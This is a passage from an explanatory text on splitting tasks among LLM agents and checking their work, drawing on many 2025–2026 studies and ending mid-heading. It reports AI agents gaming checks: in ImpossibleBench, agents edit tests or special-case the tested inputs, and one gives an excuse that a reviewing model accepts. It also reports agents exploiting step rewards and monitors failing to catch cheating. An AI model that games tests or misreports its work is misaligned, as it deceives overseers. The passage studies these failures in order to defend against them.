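These numbers are illustrative, but the paper also tested the idea on such ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Some transactions reversed or released an earlier one, identified only by its number, so an agent had to find the amount in its history or in the note it received. The single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its context was under 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it was over 36,000.

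The paper used this curve and a separate measurement of handoffs to predict that dividing the work would start to help at about ten transactions. It then compared one agent with a chain of agents that each handled five transactions.

| Transactions | Correct final balance, one agent | Correct final balance, new agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

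The chain did better at all three lengths, as predicted. But all three were well past ten, so the experiment doesn't show whether one agent would have done better on shorter ledgers. The estimate of the handoff tax was also very uncertain, with a range that included zero.

A long context can cause failures without making the model worse at the task. In the paper's pilot with the same model, arithmetic problems came after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model's arithmetic hardly changed, but at the longest setting it left out the required answer line a quarter of the time. A program reading the output would count those correct answers as failures. If this happens because the formatting instruction is so far back in the context, repeating it next to the question may be a simpler fix than splitting the task.

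Under the same model, MAKER could make a million handoffs because each one passed on the complete position of the disks. If one handoff in 100,000 lost something essential, a run of that length would have about ten failures.

If a longer context did no harm, handoffs would bring only losses. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) starts from a similar premise. A message can't contain more information about the answer than its source material, so an agent that makes full use of that material should do at least as well as one that reads only the message. In experiments with three model families, single agents matched or beat teams with the same budget of reasoning tokens. The questions required combining several facts, and contexts in such tasks are usually short.

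### Comparing single agents with teams

Kim and colleagues give an example of a planner splitting a job that can't be usefully divided. In one Minecraft task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team split the same work, with one agent handling the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time and all the agents could already see the inventory, so only the third had anything useful to do.

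On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real projects, single agents solved 52.2% and the four kinds of team solved between 44.4% and 51.1%. Each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb, derived from all their results, is that adding agents tends to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and to hurt when it succeeds more often. An exception in their data is a set of command-line tasks on which single agents scored 34.4% but teams with a coordinator scored only 27.8%.

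In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations about flights, shop orders and phone problems. The team consisted of a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the company's database and an adviser on company policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a single agent used in a fairly long conversation. The table shows some of the results.

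| Model and task | Single agent | Team | Team conversations that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, phone problems | 32.7% | 19.3% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, phone problems | 34.0% | 12.0% | 45% |
| GPT-5 nano, flights | 42.7% | 45.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, phone problems | 77.3% | 66.0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, phone problems | 91.3% | 10.7% | 68% |

The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations that met the study's basic technical checks. The exception was GPT-5 nano on flights, where the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In the two cases clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. Yang and Shi then removed the token limit for the three weakest combinations. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

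A badly designed handoff may explain much of this. The coordinator wasn't given the definitions of the database tools, so it sometimes ordered changes with tools that didn't exist or with the wrong field names. The database agent carried out only 25% of the coordinator's orders exactly as written. In a small trial, giving the coordinator the definitions raised this to 13 of 18 (72%), but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment. Their result is therefore good evidence against this team, but weaker evidence against teams whose members share a precise contract.

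According to *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Total token use kept rising as agents joined, so smaller teams used fewer tokens overall. Tokens per agent also don't measure the quality of the applications.

*WybeCoder* (2026) studied programs that a system has to prove correct, which is a strict check. It measured how many model calls one attempt could use before it became better to start a second, independent attempt. That point came at about 22 calls for agents that worked through the problem in sequence, and at about 1,200 for a system that split the problem into smaller goals. Splitting the problem therefore let one attempt make good use of far more computing.

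*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varied both the size of the parts and how much freedom agents had to reassign or split them. An intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of six comparisons, but no single setting was best in all six. Because there were 13 intermediate settings and two extremes, and most comparisons had three runs per setting, an intermediate setting would often have the highest average by chance. The smallest parts generally gave more consistent results from run to run, which is a more useful finding.

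### Do stronger models still need divided work?

A model that handles long contexts better can take on larger parts. If the ledger agent lost half as much accuracy per token, splitting the task would start to help at 42 transactions instead of 22, and the best part size would grow from about 4.5 transactions to 6.3. There are signs of this in practice. Anthropic dropped sprints when it moved to a newer model, and in the longer Checkers Jumping puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better making as many moves as it could before restarting than making one move per call.

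But strong models can also gain the most from a good division. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* describes an earlier study in which models had to work out investors' transactions from long tables of prices. Experts divided the job so that separate agents extracted the data and did the calculations for each investor. This raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and the cost by about 16%, while the weaker GPT-4o only went from 22.1 to 22.6. The 45% rule would have predicted the opposite. GPT-4o presumably failed even on the small parts, which a shorter context can't fix. Frameworks that automatically divided the same job gained at most 6.6 points, so the choice of parts mattered more than having several agents.

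### Parts for the agent and parts for the overseer

A planner may divide a job because the agent would otherwise lose track of it, or because someone needs to check part of the work before the rest depends on it. The first reason matters less as models improve, while the second depends on how hard the finished work is to judge and how much harm a mistake would do.

Even if a new model could read the refund rule, write all the tests and run them in one go, and was right 99% of the time, the shop would still want to see the list of expected refunds first. Comparing its five lines with the rule takes a minute, while a misreading of "through day 30" would be hard to notice from a report that every test passed. Contract-first decomposition likewise keeps dividing a task until the available checks can verify each part, however capable the agent is.

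Letting the shop check the list doesn't require a second agent. One agent can write the list, stop at a checkpoint until someone accepts it, and then continue with its full history, some of which could be lost in a handoff. UCAgent's single agent works through its 31 stages in much the same way.

Sub-tasks that suit the agent can also be useless to a person. Someone checking MAKER's solution at five seconds per move would need about 61 days without a break. Meyerson and colleagues argue that very small steps make agents easier to audit and control, because each agent sees little and can do little. This is plausible if programs do the auditing. A program can instantly confirm that each move is legal, and a person can read the one strategy that all the prompts share.

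It makes sense to start a test pipeline with one agent and only the checkpoints the overseer needs, and then record where the work fails. If failures become more common as the context grows, a new agent can take over at a point where a short artifact, such as the approved test cases, contains everything it needs. If failures keep occurring at one step, making that step smaller may remove information the agent needs to get it right. For example, an agent that sees only the "half refund from day 31 through day 60" part of the refund rule can't tell what the shop pays on day 30.

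## Why can every check pass and the result still be wrong?

Suppose every artifact in the refund pipeline has passed its check, and a customer who returns a $4 notebook on day 30 still gets only $2. The parts may each be correct but not fit together, or they may all follow a rule that someone misread or wrote down wrongly. The agent that did the work and the model that checked it may have made the same mistake. Or an agent may have satisfied a check without doing the task. Each cause needs a different remedy.

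### Parts that don't fit together

Suppose the shop is in New York and has already fixed its refund program. Two other components, written by different agents, supply the purchase and return dates. The sales component records dates in New York time, while the returns component uses universal time, which is four hours ahead in summer. A customer buys a notebook at 9 p.m. on June 1 and returns it at 9 p.m. on July 1.

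| | Purchase date | Return date | Days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in New York time | June 1 | July 1 | 30 |
| Both in universal time | June 2 | July 2 | 30 |
| The system as built | June 1 | July 2 | 31 |

The customer should get $4 but receives $2, even though each component does what its contract requires. The sales contract requires the date in New York, the returns contract requires the date in universal time, and the refund program correctly pays half on day 31. Either time zone would have worked if both components had used it.

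A check on one part can establish, at most, that the part meets its contract. Passing all these checks guarantees a correct whole only if no system could meet every contract and still break the overall requirement. The shop's system does meet every contract and still breaks the requirement, so more tests of each component won't help. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that accidents in engineered systems can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so checking components can't replace checking the system.

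One remedy is to check the contracts against each other before work starts. If every date must include its time zone, a program can reject a plan in which the two components use different time zones. *Maat* (2026) describes a system that runs programmed checks at handoffs, including one that tests whether details stay consistent from one agent to the next. That kind of check would detect a change in the notebook's price from $4 to $5 between agents. It could easily miss the time-zone error, because the purchase date and the return date are separate facts that don't contradict each other.

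The shop can also test the complete system, from purchase to refund. But a test that buys and returns the notebook at noon will pass, because noon in New York falls on the same date in universal time. The day count is wrong only for returns after 8 p.m., and the error changes the refund only on days 30 and 60. Whoever writes the test has to know or guess where the parts might be inconsistent.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures and concludes that agents that are competent at individual skills don't reliably succeed at complete tasks. One of its examples is TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips lasting several days. GPT-4 met all the constraints in 0.6% of its plans, although it met single constraints far more often. Later systems reached about 10% with stronger reasoning models and about 65% with added verifiers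 and critics. Some of the gap arises because small risks of failure add up across constraints, as they do across the steps of a long job. Constraints can also conflict, as when the cheapest hotel is in the wrong town for the next morning's train.

### A mistake that every later stage inherits

Software engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a product matches its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification matches what people need. If the specification is wrong, a pipeline's output can match it perfectly and still not be what people need.

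Suppose the owner meant the 30 days to start when the goods arrive, but wrote a rule that counts from the purchase. An online customer waits a week for a notebook, returns it 32 days after purchase, and gets half the price back. The test conditions, expected refunds and program all agree with the written rule, and the traceability records are complete. No check inside the pipeline can find the mistake, because nothing in the pipeline records what the owner meant.

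Agents add mistakes of their own when they write down requirements. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened in a system that tests customer-service agents for an airline, a retailer and a phone company. Such agents rarely come with a separate list of business rules, so the system uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to extract rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions and to infer others from general knowledge of the business. It turns these rules into specifications, each describing a situation, a request and the behaviour the rule requires. The researchers reviewed all 551 specifications and found that 66 were wrong.

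| What was wrong | Specifications |
|---|---|
| The source did not support the rule | 30 |
| The rule contradicted the agent's instructions or tool documentation | 19 |
| The specification left out a condition | 17 |

The model's specifications were all correct when it worked from tool descriptions, 91.2% correct when it worked from the agent's instructions, and 80.6% correct when it relied on general knowledge, so most errors arose where it had to fill a gap. One specification forbade exchanging an order for duplicate items, which the exchange tool explicitly allows. A correct agent would fail a test built on that specification.

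A requirement can also be missing. In one of the paper's examples, a customer named Alice asks the airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds it, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The instructions require the agent to identify the user, and the tool accepts any reservation number, but neither requires the reservation to belong to that user. In these tests, 45 of the 89 rules that agents broke with one model, and 44 of the 121 with another, were not stated in any document.

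Models tend to fill in missing information instead of asking for it. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study in which models invented plausible values when a user's request left out information that a tool needed. Later stages may also fail to check the output they receive from earlier ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential pipeline that produced a confident probability even though its later stages had never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

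The remedy has to come from outside the pipeline, preferably from someone who knows what the result is for. Concrete cases help, because a person who has read a rule many times may no longer notice what it leaves out. The owner might approve the written refund rule again, but would probably object to a table in which a customer with a late parcel gets $2. Agents should also be able to report missing information, so that they ask the owner about a gap instead of writing a guess into a test as the expected result.

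### Errors that the producer and the checker share

Many pipelines use one model to check another's work, on the assumption that the two won't make the same mistake. If each model accepts 10% of wrong artifacts and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two models accept wrong claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of wrong claims that both accept is

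*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both rates at 10%, this gives the following results.

| Correlation between errors | Wrong claims that both models accept |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 1 (always wrong together) | 10.0% |

The two middle rows use correlations from the study, which tested 15 open models on true and false claims from five datasets. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But mixing families hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with a second.

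Both methods read a model's judgement from its internal activity. Using the models' written answers instead raised joint acceptance of false claims from 9.1% to 13.3%. The gain from mixing families is small because the formula also depends on each model's own error rate. A checker from another company may make different mistakes, but making more of them can cancel the benefit. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so a team learns more from measuring a specific pair than from knowing who made the models.

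Other studies have found the same pattern in different kinds of work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. The paper also graded models by whether their answers matched those of a single judge model. This inflated weaker models' scores, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same error.

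Independent programmers also share errors. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents, varying the agent software, the model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening of 200 cases. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a badly worded requirement can lead several agents to make the same error.

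Redundancy still helped. Having three programs vote on each answer cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems with 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs' errors were independent. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%.

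Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models, another kind of automated judge, made errors that correlated with those of LLM judges. Adding more judges of the same type also has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much independent information as two.

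Gorbett and colleagues also tested a way to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. But this method can't detect a consistent misreading, because the answers don't contradict each other. For example, two models that take "through day 30" to mean "until day 30" will both accept that the refund on day 30 is half and reject that it is full.

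A better remedy is to base the check on evidence that the producer's mistake couldn't have affected, such as the owner's answer for day 30. If a team has to use a second model, it can plant errors, as it would to test a human reviewer, and count how many both models miss.

Replacing the checker can also cause problems if the checker chooses how to fix the work. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) selected repairs for a small model's failed attempts at simulated household tasks. They compared the repairs that worked best when the small model finished the task with those that worked best when a larger model finished it. The small model's success rate was 25 percentage points lower with the repairs selected for the larger model. So when a stronger model rejects an artifact, its preferred fix should be tried with the agent that will use it.

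### Passing the check instead of doing the task

Suppose a coding agent receives the correct refund rule and a faulty test that requires half a refund on day 30. No program can satisfy both. The agent should follow the rule and report the faulty test, but it could instead make the program refund half on day 30 and report that every test passes.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a benchmark built from conflicts like this one. It uses 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming exercises, and 349 from SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, a language model made two faulty versions of the tests. One changed a single expected result, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. The researchers told the agents to follow the written description, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. An agent could pass the tests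 only by departing from these instructions, so the pass rate measured how often agents cheated.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially or made a comparison succeed whatever the answer was.

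The researchers tried several remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on cheating | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench with contradictory tests | GPT-5 fell only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench |
| Hidden tests | Fell to nearly zero | Agents solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Read-only tests | Agents could no longer edit the tests | Other shortcuts still worked |
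| An option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| One submission instead of several | Fell from 38% to 33%, averaged over the models | Success on ordinary tasks fell from 83% to 80% |
| A model that reviews the transcript | Detected 86–89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench | Detected only 42–65% on SWE-bench |

The reviewing models sometimes accepted a plausible excuse. In one case, the task was to stop a program from relying on outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and said this preserved compatibility with older software, and the reviewer approved it. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether Claude invented the justification or misunderstood the task.

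Letting the agent stop and ask for a person is useful because it gives the agent an honest way to finish. The refund pipeline similarly lets a failing test for day 30 stay in the suite with an explanation. Read-only tests are also easy to combine with the other remedies.

Every task in this benchmark is impossible to complete honestly, so the rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier. Quan and colleagues studied two 2026 models on a related problem, in which agents complete a customer's request but break a stated rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ignored or misapplied the rule in 44 of the specifications, and Qwen-3.8-Flash did so in 77. Those agents had no tests to pass, so these figures don't show whether they would game a check.

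### How often do multi-agent systems fail in these ways?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the most widely used classification of such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They defined 14 kinds and used a language model to label 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
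| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Drifting away from the task (7.4%), not asking about something unclear (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Approving wrong work (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These are shares of the failures the model labelled, so they don't show how often a run fails. They also don't measure all four causes described above, because the classification has no separate category for a mistake that two agents share or for an agent that games a check. Someone labelling the transcript would probably record either as approval of wrong work.

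One system in the study wrote a chess program that compiled but didn't follow the rules of chess. The system had checked a property of the code but not whether a person could play chess with it. Cemri and colleagues report that adding a check on the overall objective improved task success by 15.6%.

Later researchers have applied the classification to newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that approving wrong work was the failure that best distinguished unsuccessful runs from successful ones.

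| Model | Unsuccessful runs with this failure | Successful runs with this failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Some of this difference follows from the definition, because an agent that delivers a wrong answer has usually approved it. More surprisingly, half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained a wrong approval (last column), so its success in those runs can't have depended on that approval being right.

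The categories also change when agents belong to different owners and can't see each other's information. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some problems disappear, such as losing a shared conversation history, while others become more serious, such as distortion of a task's scope during delegation. An agent may also delegate part of a job and then fail to integrate the result, so that even a correct artifact doesn't contribute to the finished job.

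### Has every path in the workflow been tried?

A pipeline can complete all its trial jobs without using some of its connections. For example, if every trial rule was clear, the designer has never had to return an unclear condition to the analyst, and might first try to do so during a real dispute.

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) adapts code coverage to this problem. Its program reads a workflow's source code and maps the agents, the tools each agent may and may not use, and the agents it can hand work to. Every item on the map becomes something to test. A small airline workflow has 13 items: three agents, two permitted uses of a tool, four forbidden ones and four possible handoffs.

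For each item, a language model writes a customer message intended to trigger it, without naming the agent or tool. A program runs the message and checks the log for the expected event. If the event didn't happen, the model gets the events that occurred instead and tries again, for up to five attempts. In one workflow, the first three requests for help in Spanish failed to trigger a handoff to the Spanish-speaking agent because the first agent answered them itself. The fourth request was for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, and the handoff took place.

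The researchers tested ten workflows with 403 items in all.

| Event | Items | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a permitted tool | 65 | 45 (69%) |
| An agent hands work to another | 41 | 31 (76%) |
| An agent tries to use a forbidden tool | 248 | 23 (9%) |

The remaining 49 items are the agents themselves. The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 for permitted tools and 36 of 48 for handoffs, but only the numbers in the table add up to 403.

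In the first two rows, a missing event means the tests provided no evidence about that connection. Most of the misses involved agents that a request could reach only through several handoffs, or agents whose roles overlapped. In the last row, each event is a fault that developers can fix. In one financial workflow, a planner was meant to pass its work to a verifier, but when a customer asked for a complete answer with the verification included, the planner could try to use the verifier's tools itself. A rule that separates producers from checkers does little if an ordinary request can bypass it, so a governed pipeline should test for this. In the refund pipeline, for instance, developers could give the test writer a failing test and a good reason to edit the approved cases, then check whether it tries to.

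The experiments used one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and ran each test series once with simulated tools. Six of the ten workflows had at least one violation, but finding none in the other four doesn't prove they are safe. Coverage also doesn't measure whether an answer is right. When a tool returned deliberately garbled data, an agent sometimes wrote a plausible reply from it, and the test still passed because the agent had called the right tool and the run hadn't crashed. The time-zone error could also go undetected despite full coverage, since a purchase and return at noon use both components.

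### Checks on the parts and checks on the whole

After the airline's agent adds Alice's bag to Bob's reservation, the database looks the same as it would if Bob had made the request, so an examiner who sees only the final state would find nothing wrong.

Quan and colleagues measured how common this is. For each specification, AgenTest sets up a database in which the rule applies, has a simulated customer talk to the agent, and checks the messages, tool calls and database changes. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, customers who behaved normally exposed violations of only six specifications. The total rose to 89 when some customers behaved awkwardly, for example by narrowly missing a deadline or asking about someone else's order. On Qwen-3.8-Flash, AgenTest found violations of 121 specifications.

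| Runs in which the agent broke a rule | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The database did not change | 42% | 37% |
| The database changed, but a run that followed the rules could have produced the same state | 18% | 22% |
| The final state revealed the violation | 40% | 41% |

So in about 60% of these runs, the final state couldn't reveal the problem, although the agent had changed the database in many of them. The system provoked these violations on purpose, and the mix could be different in everyday use.

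Testing one rule at a time also has a weakness. Quan and colleagues compared their system with three existing methods that build tests around tasks.

| Violated specifications | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found only by testing one rule at a time | 83 | 97 |
| Found only by testing tasks | 20 | 25 |
| Found by both | 6 | 24 |

AgenTest had tested every rule in the middle row but missed the violations, most of which appeared only when a customer pursued several goals in one conversation, such as booking a flight and asking for compensation. The totals show that each approach finds errors that the other misses. They don't show that tests of single rules are four times as valuable, because one of the other methods judged runs mainly by the final state of the database.

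Quan and colleagues suggest that dividing a customer's request into parts with one goal each could prevent some of these violations, as long as something enforces the rules that apply across the parts. For example, if the airline allows one compensation payment per cancelled flight, two agents can each approve a payment that passes its own check, and the two payments together break the limit.

The refund pipeline also needs both kinds of check. The early check on the expected refunds catches a misreading, and a test that runs a complete purchase and return in the evening catches the time-zone error. The second test should log each step as well as the final payment, since a correct amount could still have gone to the wrong customer. A harmful purpose may also be visible only when the parts are viewed together, because each can look harmless on its own.

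## Can checkable parts let a person supervise an agent that knows more?

The owner can judge the refund tests because they know the refund rule. Suppose instead that an agent knows more about transit than anyone on a city council and recommends one of two designs for the city's transit system. Nobody on the council can tell from the recommendation alone whether it is right. But they may be able to judge some of the claims behind it, such as what a similar line cost elsewhere or how many people travel a certain route.

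Researchers call this idea *factored cognition*. The hypothesis is that much of what a capable model knows can be supported by an argument made of steps a person could follow, even if the whole argument is too long for anyone to read. The model may have reached its answer some other way.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method called *iterated amplification*. The transit example is theirs. Each round goes as follows:

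1. A person takes a question and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give that combined answer directly.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. The standard for a good answer comes from how the person divides the questions and weighs the replies, not from an outside score. The method therefore depends on a person with several copies of the model doing better than one copy alone, though even a small improvement gives the model something to learn from.

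Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a problem, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a fixed program divided the problems instead of a person, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can divide real problems usefully.

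The finished model in iterated amplification also answers without splitting the task into parts, and it may use a different method from the one the person used. The parts exist only during training, so the overseer can't inspect them for each new job, as they can in a test pipeline.

### Summaries of books the reviewers had not read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried a related method with people and a real task. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained.

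People wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two summaries from the model. They compared each summary only with the text it directly condensed, so they could judge even the summary of the whole book without reading the book. Each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much if they had needed to read the whole book.

For the final evaluation, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that human-written summaries sometimes received. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than people's.

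Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries of any separate part, because errors at each level carried over to the next. Some errors could not be detected at the level where they began. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model's input was only that passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. A reviewer who read only that passage might well accept this. A slowly growing resentment might never appear in the final summary, because it is too minor in each chapter to mention.

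The parts did make errors easier to trace. A reader who doubts a single fact in the final summary can follow it back to the passage it came from.

### Rewarding each step or only the result

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. An *outcome reward* scores only the final result, while a *process reward* scores each step and adds up the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that outcome rewards take little effort to compute where a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step caused a success or failure.

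Two early studies compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on only the final answer, using mathematics problems. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that both kinds led to similar rates of correct final answers on school problems, but step-level feedback improved the reasoning more. In their best system, 3.4% of the solutions with a correct answer contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used human labels for about 800,000 individual steps. A model trained on these labels picked a correct solution from many attempts at a competition problem 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final answers.

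Developers then began training models on large sets of problems whose answers a program could check, and some abandoned step rewards. DeepSeek gave three reasons in its January 2025 report on the R1 model: general reasoning has no obvious division into steps, labelling the steps was either unreliable or too slow, and the model in training can exploit a model that scores its steps.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training agents, describes web agents that learned to exploit a reward for each separate step. They kept filling in fields and never submitted the form. Suppose each filled field earns 0.1 and submitting the form earns 1. An agent that completes a five-field form and submits it earns 1.5, but one that refills the same field 20 times earns 2.

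Rewarding steps only when the whole task succeeds causes a different problem, because an untrained agent never succeeds and so learns nothing. The guide recommends rewarding progress only when a program can confirm it from the state of the page, and reserving extras such as efficiency bonuses for attempts that reach the goal.

Several methods reward individual steps but tie those rewards to the final result. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that a trustworthy check on the final answer is hard to exploit, while a learned step scorer can be biased. *PRPO* (2026) reports that models trained on step rewards alone can collapse, and adjusts those rewards to follow the outcome. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses step scores to rank wrong solutions against each other, so that fluent but wrong reasoning earns no bonus overall.

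Step rewards can still help. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), data-analysis agents trained with step rewards outperformed agents trained only on outcomes. The outcome-only agents' rewards stopped rising after about 200 training steps. But tying step rewards to the outcome requires a reliable way to check the outcome, and the council has no reliable way to check a transit design.

### A flaw that nobody can find

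*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to help a person supervise a model that knows more than they do. Two models argue about an answer, and the person judges which is right. The model arguing against the answer only has to lead the person to one faulty part, rather than explain everything that is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and a critic claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The critic disputes a step that uses a software library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

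This works only if the critic can find the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was flawed, but neither could locate the flaw. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

A version of one of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has none. To support this, the debater divides the range where the smaller factor could lie into 100 parts, so that the factor is equally likely to be in any of them, and claims that each part contains no factor. Exactly one of the 100 claims is false. The honest debater knows this, but can only say that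 each claim is 99% likely to be true.

Suppose a human judge can check an argument's 100 steps one at a time. At the start, the judge thinks it equally likely that every step is right or that exactly one is wrong. The judge then checks randomly chosen steps, and each one turns out to be right.

| Steps checked, all right | Chance that a flawed argument would pass | Chance that the argument is sound |
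|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 53% |
| 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 90 | 10% | 91% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% |

Ten successful checks tell the judge almost nothing. A judge who can afford to check all 100 steps doesn't need a debate.

Assigning a probability to each step doesn't solve the problem. In the 100-step job described earlier, independent steps with the same 99% reliability would all be right about 37% of the time, but the RSA conclusion is certainly false. So the judge can't use the confidence in each step to work out how far to trust the conclusion.

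The judge could reject any long argument that needs every step to be right, but many honest arguments are like this too. A dishonest critic can attack an honest argument of this kind by insisting that some step is wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the RSA example to fool anyone, since a judge can learn that factoring is hard. The physics arguments contained no such clue. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

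They believed the problem could also limit iterated amplification, where a bad division would contain questions that the model can't answer, and the person combining the answers might not notice.

### Prover-estimator debate

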